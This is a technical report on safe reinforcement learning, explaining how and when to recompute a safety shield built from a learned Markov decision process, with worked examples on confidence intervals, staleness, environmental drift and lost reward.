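# When to recompute a shield built from a learned model: fixed intervals, change triggers and doubling epochs

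## What is a shield, and why must a learned one be recomputed?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, observes the result, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Some of its errors do damage. A shield limits these errors by allowing only certain actions in each state of the environment and blocking the rest. Engineers compute a shield, a step called synthesis, from a model of the environment and a statement of what must not happen there. Often no model is available in advance, so it has to be learned from the agent's own experience. The shield then falls out of date as data arrive, and may block actions that the newer data indicate are safe or allow ones they indicate are unsafe. Computing the shield again from the updated model, called resynthesis, corrects this but takes computing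 time, so somebody has to decide when to do it.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields to reinforcement learning from earlier work on enforcing safety in running systems. They compute their shield once, before the agent starts. The shield must keep the system safe while interfering as little as possible, so it forbids an action only if the action could endanger safety. It can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, call these a pre-shield and a post-shield. Their software, TempestPy, computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, because the computation can be heavy. It stores the results and looks them up while the agent runs.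 A shield needs to be computed only once if the model is correct and never changes.

### The model, the safety rule and the filter

The model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, and a transition function T, where T(s,a,s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. That probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the agent's task is to find a policy that earns a high reward.

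A safety specification states that "something bad should never happen", as Alshiekh and colleagues put it. Their examples are a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre and a valve that, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. A rule of this kind is a *safety* rule because any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. For most purposes, the engineer can simply mark some states as unsafe and count a run as safe if it never enters one.

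A shield must look further ahead than the next state. In another example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must also rule out states from which the car can no longer stop in time. Finding those states requires a calculation over the whole model, which is why synthesis takes so much computation.

The earliest shields forbade every action that could ever lead to a bad state, however small the probability. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that when outcomes are partly random, such a shield may block most of what the agent could do. A probabilistic shield allows some risk. The most relevant version here is from Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It has a horizon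 h, the number of steps it looks ahead, and a risk threshold θ, the highest probability of a violation allowed over those steps.

Write P(s,k) for the highest probability, over all policies, of staying safe for the next k steps from state s. For an unsafe state it is 0, and for a safe state with no steps left to go it is 1. Everything else follows by working backwards:

P(s,a,k) = Σ T(s,a,s′) · P(s′,k−1), summed over the possible next states s′

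P(s,k) = the largest P(s,a,k) over all actions a

The shield allows action a in state s if P(s,a,h) ≥ 1 − θ, where P(s,a,h) is the probability that an agent stays safe for h steps if it takes a and then acts as safely as the model permits. Brorholt and colleagues use θ = 0.05 and h = 100 by default.

In some states, no action meets the required safety probability. The agent must still act, so the shield allows every action whose safety probability is within a small margin κ of the best available. Suppose three actions have safety probabilities of 0.80, 0.795 and 0.70, and the required probability is 0.95. With κ = 0.01, the default used by Brorholt and colleagues, the shield allows the first two. Pranger and Könighofer allow only the safest action in such a state, plus any that tie with it.

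The rule applies θ to each decision separately and ignores the risks the agent took to reach the current state. Two decisions in a row, each with a 10% chance of disaster, together carry a 19% chance, though each passes when θ is 0.10. Heck and colleagues stress that standard probabilistic shields therefore do not keep the risk of a whole run below θ, even when the model is exact.

### Learning the model from visit counts

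Now take the probabilities away. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the engineer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent's experience fills the gap. Each time it takes action a in state s, the program records where it landed. Let n, also written N(s,a), be the visit count, the number of times the agent has tried a in s. If k of those trials led to s′, the obvious estimate of T(s,a,s′) is the fraction k/n. This is a point estimate, a single number with no margin of error attached. (In practice the program usually adds a few imaginary observations of each possible outcome, so that the estimate starts near an even split instead of jumping to 0 or 1 after the first trial.)

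Five bad outcomes in a hundred trials and fifty in a thousand give the same point estimate, and the second deserves more trust. A shield built on point estimates treats them alike, which is why, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found, it can break its own safety threshold when data are short. The usual remedy is to put an interval around each estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, supplies the half-width:

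half-width = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Here δ is the error probability, the accepted chance that the true value falls outside the interval. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the visit count, so halving the width takes four times as many visits. The width depends on δ only through a logarithm, so greater confidence takes relatively few extra visits. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* that the formula requires independent samples from a fixed distribution, so it does not suit an environment whose probabilities drift. For that case they offer a Bayesian interval, which can widen again when new data contradict the old.

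Replacing every unknown probability in an MDP with its interval gives an interval MDP. This represents a family of ordinary MDPs, one for each choice of probabilities that lie within the intervals and sum to 1. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this step from learned model to interval model as common to formal verification and machine learning. The step yields "probably approximately correct" guarantees, which hold with a stated high probability.

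To get such a guarantee for the whole model, the allowed error probability δ has to cover all the intervals at once. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) divides δ equally among the uncertain transitions. With 1,000 such transitions, each interval gets δ/1,000. The true MDP then lies inside the interval MDP with probability at least 1 − δ.

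A family of models gives a range of estimates for an action's risk, and the shield must be based on one of them. A robust shield assumes the worst case by giving the most dangerous next states as much probability as their intervals allow at each backward step of the calculation. It allows an action only if the action is safe enough under that assumption. An optimistic shield assumes the best case by giving those states as little probability as their intervals allow. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies between 10% and 30% in an application that tolerates 20%. The robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it.

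These two readings explain most of what happens to a shield as data come in. A robust shield starts out strict, because with no data every interval is wide and almost every action looks dangerous in the worst case. As the counts rise, the intervals shrink, the worst case improves, and more actions pass. Galesloot and colleagues observe this even with θ held fixed. An optimistic shield starts out lenient and becomes stricter as the data rule out the more favorable possibilities. Neither change is steady, since an unlucky run of outcomes shifts the estimate and can push the upper end of an interval back up. The agent keeps using the old table of allowed actions until someone recomputes the shield with the new counts.

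Recomputing after every step would keep the table current, and may be practical for a toy problem. But one new observation changes the interval for one state and action, and that change can spread backwards to the safety probability of every state from which the agent might reach that state. In the worst case, the program has to repeat the whole calculation. The largest benchmark of Galesloot and colleagues, a version of Pacman, has about 118,000 states with four actions in each. Brorholt and colleagues identify estimating the model and then computing the shield as the most computationally demanding steps in their method.

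### Logging, synthesis and putting in force

People speak of "updating the shield" as if it were one act. It is really three, and they can happen at quite different times.

Each time the agent takes a step, the program logs it by adding one to a count, which takes almost no computation. Most of the computation is in synthesis, when the program copies the counts, builds the interval MDP from that copy, and works out which actions pass. The copy is called the snapshot, and data logged after it don't affect the result. Finally, the program puts the new shield in force by replacing the old table with the new one.

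The algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues logs data at every step but synthesizes a shield only at the start of every thousandth episode, where an episode is one run of the agent from an initial state to an end. The agent waits during synthesis and begins the next episode under the new shield, so no data are logged between the snapshot used for synthesis and the switch to the new shield. If the agent kept working during synthesis, the new shield would not reflect the data logged in that time.

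The staleness of the shield in force is the number of steps since the snapshot it was built from. If the program takes a snapshot at step 10,000 and the agent takes 500 steps during synthesis, the new shield comes into force at step 10,500 with a staleness of 500. If the next snapshot is at step 20,000 and synthesis again takes 500 steps, the first shield stays in force until step 20,500, when its staleness reaches 10,500. Because staleness is counted from the snapshot, swapping in a shield quickly doesn't make it less stale if it was built from old data.

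Staleness is still a crude measure. It counts steps anywhere in the environment, but the shield's verdict on an action depends on trials of that action and of those that may follow it. If the agent has spent 10,000 steps in parts of the environment that don't affect the verdict on an action, the old verdict is as reliable as a recomputed one.

An epoch is the period during which one shield or policy stays in force. In Brorholt and colleagues' default setting, an epoch lasts 1,000 episodes. The literature on UCRL2, a learning algorithm that keeps one optimistic policy until its data have grown enough to justify another, uses "episode" for what this report calls an epoch.

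Regret puts a price on delay. It is the reward lost, over a whole run, against the best policy of a stated comparison class:

regret after t steps = (expected reward of the best policy in the class over t steps) − (reward the agent collected)

Regret depends on the class of policies against which an agent is compared. In a benchmark called crossroads, where the more rewarding of two roads is also the dangerous one, the final policies that Brorholt and colleagues obtained without a shield earned 9.57 on average and were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With their default shield, the policies earned 5.12 and were unsafe in 0.0%. The shielded agent has a large regret relative to all policies, but most or all of it disappears when the comparison includes only policies that respect the safety limit, since the limit forbids the more rewarding road. The sensible class for judging a recomputation schedule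 is the set of policies that a shield computed from the true model would allow. Even then, regret combines the delay in gathering enough data with the delay in acting on them, and the schedule is responsible only for the second.

### An action that becomes admissible at trial 1,060

A small example separates the two delays. In one state, an action leads to an unsafe state with a true probability of 0.05, and otherwise to a state from which the agent can certainly stay safe. The risk threshold θ is 0.10, so a shield built from the true probabilities would allow the action. A second action in the same state is clearly safe, so the fallback is never used. The error probability δ for this one interval is 0.01.

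The robust shield judges the action by the upper end of its interval, which is the estimate plus the half-width. If the estimate equals the truth, the shield needs

0.05 + √( ln(200) / (2n) ) ≤ 0.10

and so a half-width of at most 0.05. Since ln(200) is about 5.298, this gives n ≥ 5.298 / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,059.7. The action becomes admissible at trial 1,060.

| Trials of the action | Half-width | Highest plausible risk | Robust shield from this snapshot |
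|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.163 | 0.213 | blocks |
| 500 | 0.073 | 0.123 | blocks |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.101 | blocks |
| 1,060 | 0.050 | 0.100 | allows |
| 4,240 | 0.025 | 0.075 | allows |

An optimistic shield would allow the action from the start, because the lower end of the interval never rises above 0.05. But it would also keep allowing an unsafe action, with a true risk of 0.15, until the half-width fell below 0.05, which again takes 1,060 trials.

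The example makes two simplifications. The first is that it fixes the estimate at the true value, whereas real estimates vary by chance. After about a thousand trials, an error of 0.007 is ordinary, and it moves the crossing point to roughly 815 or 1,430 trials, depending on its direction. Fixing the estimate removes this variation, so any difference between two schedules comes from the schedules themselves.

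The other, stronger simplification is that trials arrive whether or not the shield allows the action. Normally a blocked action produces no data, so a robust shield built on few observations can close off regions that are in fact safe and never get the data to correct the mistake. Brorholt and colleagues ran into this problem and let the agent sometimes choose at random among all actions, including blocked ones, with probability 0.05 at each step in their experiments. In a state with four actions, a blocked action is then tried on about one visit in 80, so 1,060 trials take about 84,800 visits. The example assumes that blocked actions are occasionally tried in this way, and it counts time in trials of the action.

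The threshold of 1,060 trials also depends on how the intervals are calculated. If δ = 0.01 had to cover a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, each interval would get an error probability of 0.00001, and the threshold would rise to 2,442 trials. Using tighter intervals than Hoeffding's would lower it. Such changes shift the threshold equally for every recomputation schedule.

Before trial 1,060, a robust shield blocks the action under every schedule, because the data do not yet support allowing it. From trial 1,060 on, the data do support it, and the action stays blocked only because a new shield has not been computed or put into force. A snapshot taken at trial 1,059 has one observation too few, so the shield built from it blocks the action for its whole epoch. The measure of a schedule is therefore its lateness, the number of trials from trial 1,060 until a shield that allows the action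 comes into force.

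## When is an out-of-date shield unsafe?

An out-of-date shield is unsafe only when it allows an action that newer data or a change in the environment would rule out. A robust shield that still blocks a safe action after trial 1,060 reduces the agent's reward but not its safety. If the environment stays the same, a robust shield stays as safe as when it was computed, with one exception. A shield built on point estimates or optimistic assumptions, however, may allow a dangerous action until someone recomputes it from data that reveal the risk. If the environment changes, any shield can become unsafe.

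### Safe for one decision or for a whole run

What counts as unsafe depends on the guarantee the shield is meant to provide. For single decisions, Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action their robust shield allows leaves the agent some way to keep its risk from that state onward within θ. A stronger guarantee limits the probability of a violation over the whole run, starting from the initial state, to at most p, whatever the agent tries to do.

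Heck and colleagues showed that when the model is exactly right, the classical shield gives the stronger guarantee but the widely used δ-shield does not. The classical shield allows only the safest actions in each state, while the δ-shield blocks an action only if its risk is too far above the lowest achievable in that state. Here δ is a tolerance, unrelated to the error probability. In a power-management benchmark, a reward-seeking agent under one δ-shield reached a bad state with probability 0.479, the same as with no shield, whether the limit was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.2.

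Heck and colleagues' own remedy adds permissions one at a time. The program starts from the classical shield, takes a choice the agent has tried to make, and calculates the highest risk any agent could reach if the shield allowed that choice. It keeps the permission only if that risk stays within the limit. On the same benchmark, this held the risk to 0.010, 0.047 and 0.062 for the three limits. They also define a "pessimistic" shield, which meets the limit, and an "optimistic" one, which may not. These names refer to assumptions about what the agent would have done on paths it did not take, not to intervals around probabilities.

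No shield can keep risk within a limit strictly between 0 and 1 in every environment without sometimes interfering with a safe agent. Suppose a coin flip sends the agent to room A or room B, and in each room one action leads to certain disaster and another avoids it. With a limit of 0.5, an agent may take the disastrous action in one room but not in both. When the agent is in room A, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in room B. The shield therefore has to block the disastrous action in at least one room, even if an agent would take that action only in that room and so stay within the limit.

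The same example shows why it matters when a shield is replaced. Suppose the program may add permissions in the middle of a run. The agent lands in room A and proposes the disastrous action. Allowing it there keeps the total risk at 0.5, so the program allows it. If the coin had sent the agent to room B, the program would have allowed the action there by the same calculation. Every shield passes the check, yet every run with this agent ends in disaster. Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield at every step can let unsafe policies through in this way, and they change their shield only between episodes.

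### A robust shield in an unchanging environment

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove the whole-run guarantee for a shield computed from a learned model. Their shield keeps a violation budget that starts at p. Before each action, the agent divides the budget among the possible next states. The shield then checks that the expected budget after the action does not exceed the current budget, even under the worst probabilities in the learned set.

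Suppose the current budget is 0.10 and an action leads to state A with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise to state B. Budgets of 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B fail the check, because in the worst case B has probability 0.6 and the expected budget is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.11, above the current 0.10. Lowering B's budget to 0.13 reduces the result to 0.098, so the action passes. Each state s must also receive a budget of at least β(s), an upper bound on the risk from s when the agent acts as safely as possible and the probabilities are the worst in the set.

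The soundness theorem assumes that:

- the parts of the environment relevant to safety reduce to a finite set of states;
- for every one of these states and every action, the true probabilities lie in the learned set;
- β is a valid bound, meaning that one more backward step of the calculation raises it nowhere, and its value in the initial state is at most p.

Every policy that obeys the shield then violates the specification with probability at most p in the true environment. The second assumption is the statistical one, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ if δ is split among the intervals, as before.

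Counts alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the engineer knows which transitions exist or that every existing transition has at least some known probability p_min. In the second case, the agent needs enough trials to rule out an unseen outcome. Their interval formula requires 1,215 trials of an action if p_min is 0.01, each interval has an error probability of 0.00001 and every trial has led to the same next state.

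The theorem does not depend on the age of the data. The stored intervals are fixed, and so are the true probabilities if the environment does not change. Intervals that contained the true probabilities at step 10,000 therefore still contain them at step 10,000,000. The accepted chance δ that the intervals missed them comes from the original sample and does not grow while the shield is in force. If the intervals did miss them, the shield is unsound from its first step, and a long epoch keeps it in use for longer.

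The exception is a state in which no action met the threshold, so the shield fell back on the best ones available. Galesloot and colleagues assume for their theorem that there are no such states. In the earlier example, the required safety probability was 0.95 and the shield allowed two actions with values of 0.80 and 0.795. Suppose these were worst-case values and later data raise them to 0.96 and 0.91. A new shield would allow only the first action, but the old one still allows the second, whose risk may be as high as 9%. Even a robust shield can therefore be unsafe in these states when it is out of date. This happens mostly early in learning, when wide intervals make such states common.

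### A point-estimate or optimistic shield in an unchanging environment

A shield built from point estimates has no margin for sampling error. Suppose an action has a true risk of 0.15 and the threshold θ is 0.10. After 20 trials, there is about a 40% chance of having seen at most two bad outcomes, in which case the estimate passes. After 200 trials, the chance that the estimate passes is about 3%. If an engineer keeps the shield from trial 20 until trial 200, there is therefore about a 40% chance that the agent can take an action that should be forbidden, even though most of the data needed to correct the error arrived long before trial 200.

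Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built each shield from one fixed sample, with between 10 and 20,000 simulator draws per state and action, in two variants each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pacman. At small and moderate sample sizes, the shields based on point estimates frequently missed the required safety probability, though the agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields met it wherever the program could construct them, but in slippery Pacman the smallest samples left the intervals too wide for any shield to meet the requirement. Each measurement averages three random seeds, with 15 evaluation episodes, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single value. The researchers did not recompute the shields during these runs, but an agent that keeps using a shield built from a small sample is in the same position.

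An optimistic shield also errs towards allowing risky actions, by design. In the earlier example, it can block the action with a risk of 0.15 only from trial 1,060. Suppose it takes consecutive snapshots at trials 1,000 and 2,000. If the agent keeps choosing the action, it will do so 940 times after there were enough data to block it, with an expected 141 unsafe outcomes.

When a shield wrongly allows a dangerous action, the agent can try that action and collect plenty of data on it, so only the schedule delays the correction. But recomputing a point-estimate shield can also make it less safe. After a run of lucky outcomes, the estimated risk of an action that the old shield rightly blocked can fall below the threshold, and the new shield will allow it. More data make such errors rarer, so newer shields are still safer on average.

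### An environment that changes

If the true probabilities change, intervals that once contained them may no longer do so. How much less safe this makes the shield depends on the size of the change and on the horizon.

Let T₀ be the true transition probabilities at the time of the snapshot and T₁ those of today. For one state and action, the total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences, which equals the largest disagreement over the probability of any group of next states. Let d be the largest such distance anywhere in the model. Write P₀ and P₁ for the highest achievable safety probabilities under the old and new transitions. With no steps left to go, they are equal. For k steps, the difference for one action splits into two parts:

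P₀(s,a,k) − P₁(s,a,k) = Σ [T₀(s,a,s′) − T₁(s,a,s′)] · P₀(s′,k−1) + Σ T₁(s,a,s′) · [P₀(s′,k−1) − P₁(s′,k−1)]

The first sum is at most d, because P₀ lies between 0 and 1. The second is an average of the differences with one step fewer to go, so it is at most whatever bound held there. Taking the best action in each state cannot enlarge the gap. Each step therefore adds at most d, and over the whole horizon

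|P₀(s,a,h) − P₁(s,a,h)| ≤ h · d

Related bounds also grow with the number of steps. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) replaces a continuous model with a grid, and the resulting error in the probability of staying safe for N steps grows in proportion to N. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the lost reward using a term that multiplies the number of steps by the total variation distance between the learned and true models.

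Suppose the environment drifts by at most 0.000001 per step in this measure, the horizon is 100, and the shield is 500 steps old. Then d is at most 0.0005, and the error can reach 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05. With θ = 0.05, an action that the shield correctly passed at a 5% risk may now carry a 10% risk. The actual error can come close to this bound. If the chance of disaster at every step rises from 0 to 0.0005, the risk over 100 steps rises from 0 to 4.88%. Most changes do less harm, because they affect distant states or shift probability between equally safe ones.

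The calculation compares two fixed models, but the environment keeps drifting over the next 100 steps. Including that drift raises the possible error to about 0.055.

An engineer who knows the drift rate can reserve part of the risk threshold for it. Synthesizing the shield with θ = 0.04 when the application tolerates 0.05 leaves a margin of 0.01. With a horizon of 100, the margin lasts 0.01 / (100 × 0.000001) = 100 steps, ignoring drift during the look-ahead. A horizon of 10 would extend this to 1,000 steps, but the shield would miss dangers further ahead. Often the rate is unknown, and the engineer has to detect the change from the data.

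Recomputing also protects less against drift than the bound suggests, because a fresh snapshot contains old data. In the earlier example, 1,060 trials of a blocked action took about 84,800 visits. If these visits are spread evenly over at least as many steps, the average trial is at least 42,400 steps old. At the assumed drift rate, the estimate could already be wrong by 0.042 when the shield is computed, nearly as much as the interval's half-width of 0.05. Besides recomputing, the program therefore has to either discard or discount old observations, or use intervals that can widen again, such as those of Suilen and colleagues.

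### The statistical price of recomputing often

Each time a shield is recomputed from new counts, there is another chance that the intervals miss the true values. If each of 17 shields has an error probability of 0.01, the chance that at least one is unsound can be as high as 17 × 0.01 = 0.17. It is usually lower because successive snapshots share most of their data. For 200 shields, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 2, which provides no guarantee because a probability can never exceed 1.

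The simplest fix is to divide δ among the planned syntheses. With m syntheses, Hoeffding's half-width becomes √( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) ), which is wider than for a single synthesis by a factor of √( ln(2m/δ) / ln(2/δ) ). For δ = 0.01, that is about 24% wider for 17 syntheses and 41% for 200. Recomputing more often can therefore delay when an action becomes admissible. In the earlier example, this happens at trial 1,627 with 17 syntheses and trial 2,120 with 200, instead of trial 1,060. The relative widening is smaller when δ already has to cover many transitions. With 1,000 transitions, 17 syntheses widen the intervals by 11% and 200 by 20%.

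Division alone leaves another gap, because the guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds only at a sample size chosen before seeing any data, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) stresses. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can choose the size beforehand because they sample from a simulator, but an agent that learns while acting cannot. How often it has tried an action by step 10,000 depends on the results of earlier trials. A change trigger makes the problem worse because the timing of the snapshot also depends on the data. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) warns of the same problem when analysts recompute an interval continuously and draw conclusions at a time that depends on the data.

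A confidence sequence solves both problems. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, such that with probability at least 1 − δ every interval contains the true value. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) constructs sequences that need no final sample size set in advance and hold for small samples as well as large ones. *Universal Inference* (2019) notes that such intervals remain valid even at times chosen afterwards. The program can then recompute the shield after every step, or whenever a trigger fires, without dividing δ among the syntheses.

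The method resembles a bet. Suppose someone claims that an action's risk is q, and a gambler with one unit of money bets against the claim at odds that are fair, or worse than fair, if it is true. The chance that the gambler's capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The confidence sequence consists, at each moment, of the values of q against which the capital is still below 1/δ. For outcomes that are simply safe or unsafe, one standard version gives

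half-width = √( (n + r) · ln( (n + r) / (r δ²) ) ) / (2n)

The engineer fixes the constant r in advance, and it determines the number of trials at which the sequence is tightest relative to an ordinary interval. With r = 90, that number is near 1,060, where the sequence's interval is about 10% wider than Hoeffding's.

| Intervals, with δ = 0.01 | Syntheses covered | Trial at which the action becomes admissible |
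|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1 | 1,060 |
| Hoeffding, δ split over 17 | 17 | 1,627 |
| Hoeffding, δ split over 200 | 200 | 2,120 |
| Confidence sequence, r = 90 | any number | 1,278 |

The three Hoeffding rows assume visit counts fixed in advance. The confidence sequence is relatively wider away from its tightest point, about 34% wider than a single Hoeffding interval at 100 trials and 24% wider at 100,000. Like Hoeffding's formula, it assumes that the probability stays the same, so it does not protect against drift.

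Because all the intervals hold at the same time, the true value lies in their overlap. If the program keeps this overlap instead of the latest interval, its intervals never widen. Every action that passed a robust shield's threshold under the old intervals then still passes under the new ones, since the worst case cannot get worse. Recomputing can therefore remove only permissions that came from the fallback.

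### Growing a shield on some data and certifying it on others

Confidence sequences give error bounds for estimates of individual probabilities that stay valid however often the data are checked. Some methods guarantee only that a calculation is safe for one particular set of states, and they face a further difficulty when that set is also chosen using the data.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) studies environments, possibly with continuous states, whose transition probabilities are linear in known features with unknown coefficients. It seeks a controlled invariant set, meaning that from each state in the set the agent can remain inside it for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The algorithm starts with all the states labelled safe, removes those for which the data do not support this claim,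 and repeats until no more are removed. For a set chosen in advance, the removal step errs on the side of caution with a stated confidence. But the final set is selected using the same data, so it may have survived only because of chance variation in the sample.

The program uses separate datasets to find a new set and to check it. It runs the search on a "grow" dataset to obtain a tentative set, then collects a fresh "certify" dataset and performs the removal step once on the tentative set. If this removes no states, the set is sound with the stated confidence, and the shield takes its list of allowed actions from this second calculation. If it removes any, the old shield stays in force. The program can also reject any new set that does not contain the old one, so that noise does not shrink the safe region.

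The two datasets must be independent. They may come from parallel runs, but the certification run needs its own copy of the environment, fresh starts, its own random seed and a data-collection policy that does not depend on the current learner or shield. The agent may not learn from the certification data. Each update needs its own certification batch, either newly collected or taken from separate batches set aside beforehand.

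Using fresh data for every check requires many trials. In the one-action example, 17 checks on separate batches of 1,627 trials would take 27,659 trials, while a confidence sequence reuses every trial. The error probabilities also still add up, so 17 certifications, each at 99% confidence, allow a chance of up to 17% that at least one is wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues leave a sharper accounting of error across repeated updates to future work, and they describe updating from reused data as a practical template that needs a further argument to carry a guarantee.

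They tested their shield on a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With the shield, the number of training runs without unsafe steps rose from 9 of 30 to all 30 for each of two standard learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with DQN and fell from 23 to 20 with SARSA. The experiment set the width of the confidence margin with a tuning parameter separate from the confidence levels in the theory, so the results are evidence that the shield works in this task but do not test the guarantee.

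A robust shield computed from an interval MDP does not need separate certification data. The intervals cover every transition, so if they all contain the true probabilities, any shield computed from them is sound, including one that the program found by searching through the same data. The drawback is that the program has to divide δ among all the transitions, even those that turn out not to matter.

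## How much reward does an out-of-date shield cost?

An out-of-date shield costs reward when it blocks an action that a shield computed from the current data would allow. The agent then has to take the best action still open to it, and the loss is

lost reward = blocked opportunities × reward gap

A blocked opportunity is a visit to the state during which the agent would have taken the action with an up-to-date shield. The reward gap is the expected total reward after taking the action minus that after taking the best allowed alternative, assuming the agent then acts as well as it safely can. With a gap of 0.2, the agent loses 20 units of expected reward for every 100 blocked opportunities. If the alternative is equally good, it loses nothing.

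The gap includes all the reward the agent misses later. If a blocked action is the only way into a rewarding region, the gap at the entrance includes the value of the whole region, so the states inside don't need to be counted separately.

Lateness is measured in trials of the action, but the lost reward depends on the number of opportunities to take it, which can be much larger. In the earlier example, the agent explores at random on 5% of its steps and so tries a blocked action on about one visit in 80. A shield that comes into force 100 trials late is therefore 8,000 visits late. The agent would have explored on 400 of these visits anyway. The other 7,600 are blocked opportunities, on which it loses a total reward of 1,520. By the same calculation, the agent lost 16,112 over the 84,800 visits it took to collect the first 1,060 trials, compared with using a shield built from the true probabilities.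 That is over ten times the loss from the late recomputation.

### Measuring the loss against the best safe policy

An out-of-date shield can also raise reward by allowing an action that it should block. In the earlier example, a late optimistic shield let the agent take an action with a risk of 0.15 another 940 times. Suppose this action earns 0.2 more on average than the safe alternative, even after counting accidents. The agent then gains 188 in reward, so the late shield scores higher on reward than one recomputed on time, despite an expected 141 unsafe outcomes.

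An evaluation should therefore measure regret against the best safe policy and report the violations beside it. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) does this for agents with a safety limit on the expected cost of an episode. Its "safe objective regret" compares the agent with the best safe policy and requires every policy the agent used to be safe as well. Without that requirement, regret can be negative, like the −188 in the example. Its "constraint regret" adds up the amounts by which the expected cost exceeded the limit.

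How violations are added up also matters. For one of its algorithms, *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lets episodes below the limit offset those above it. Suppose ten episodes exceed the limit by 0.05 each and ten others stay 0.05 below it. The total violation is 0.5 under Bura and colleagues' definition and 0 under Liu, Zhou and colleagues' definition.

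As in crossroads, the size of the loss depends on what the learned shield is compared with. In a benchmark called gravity, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must avoid crashing into it. Brorholt and colleagues found that the final policies trained without a shield earned 30.35 on average and were unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the policies earned 19.86 and were unsafe in 4.5%. With the default learned shield, they earned 8.27 and were unsafe in 3.9%. The policies with the learned shield thus earned 22.08 less than the unshielded ones, but only 11.59 less than those with the shield computed from the true probabilities. The other 10.49, nearly half of the apparent loss, comes from enforcing safety, and more data or recomputation would not recover it.

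If reward and safety are combined into one score by subtracting a penalty for each violation, the ranking of two shields depends on the size of the penalty. Brorholt and colleagues trained their agents with such a penalty but counted unsafe episodes separately. In the gravity and crossroads environments, the unshielded agents remained unsafe despite a strong penalty, because the more frequent positive rewards outweighed it.

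### Data starvation

In the examples so far, data on the blocked action have kept arriving, but they stop if the agent obeys the shield at every step. Suppose the agent in the one-action example has tried the action 100 times when a robust shield blocks it because the highest plausible risk, 0.213, is above the threshold of 0.10. The agent doesn't try the action again, so the count stays at 100, the interval never narrows, and every new shield blocks the action too. At a gap of 0.2, the loss reaches 200,000 after a million visits, whether the program recomputes the shield every day or at every step.

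This is data starvation. Brorholt and colleagues say it happens because a shield cannot distinguish an action known to be risky from one with too few trials to judge. New data cannot narrow the interval of the action itself, but they can help if the doubt concerns what happens after the action, because the agent may reach the same later states by another route.

Under a robust shield, learning usually has to start with the fallback, because at first no action meets the threshold. As the agent tries the actions that the fallback allows, their intervals narrow and their worst case tends to improve. Untried actions still look as dangerous as before. Once an action meets the threshold, the fallback ends and the shield blocks every action that doesn't meet it. Which action meets it first depends partly on which one the agent happened to try most.

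Starvation can reduce safety as well as reward. In a benchmark where an aircraft must avoid another plane, Brorholt and colleagues found that the agent settled early on an imperfect route. Because the agent had flown this route often, it looked safer than the alternatives, and later shields kept the agent on it even though a safer route may have existed. The agent earned slightly more reward with the learned shield than with the shield that had full knowledge, by behaving in a slightly riskier way.

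Point estimates do not prevent starvation either, because the program adds imaginary observations to the data. With the settings of Brorholt and colleagues, it in effect adds nine for each outcome, so an action with two possible outcomes starts with an estimated risk of 0.5. If the true risk is 0.05 and the data match this exactly, the estimate falls to 0.10 only after 144 trials. In one run of a benchmark where an ant must get around a predator, the agent with this kind of shield almost never left the area near its start.

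### Getting data on blocked actions

The agent can explore outside the shield, as in the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, but the shield's guarantee doesn't cover those steps. The shield needs 1,060 trials before it allows the action with a true risk of 0.05, and 53 of them are expected to be unsafe. Random exploration would try an obviously dangerous action, with a risk of 0.5, just as often. Over the same 84,800 visits, that action would cause an expected 530 unsafe outcomes, and the agent would keep trying it afterwards. Brorholt and colleagues suggest directing exploration towards actions with few trials. An engineer could also exclude any action once its lowest plausible risk exceeds the threshold, which takes about 17 trials when the risk is 0.5.

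An optimistic shield applies this exclusion automatically, and the agent earns the reward for a safe action from the first visit. The action with a risk of 0.5 causes eight or nine unsafe outcomes before the shield can block it, but the action with a risk of 0.15 causes 159, because its risk is harder to distinguish from an acceptable risk. The agent may take these risks in quick succession, since nothing limits how often it chooses the action. Brorholt and colleagues propose starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making it stricter, but they have not tested this.

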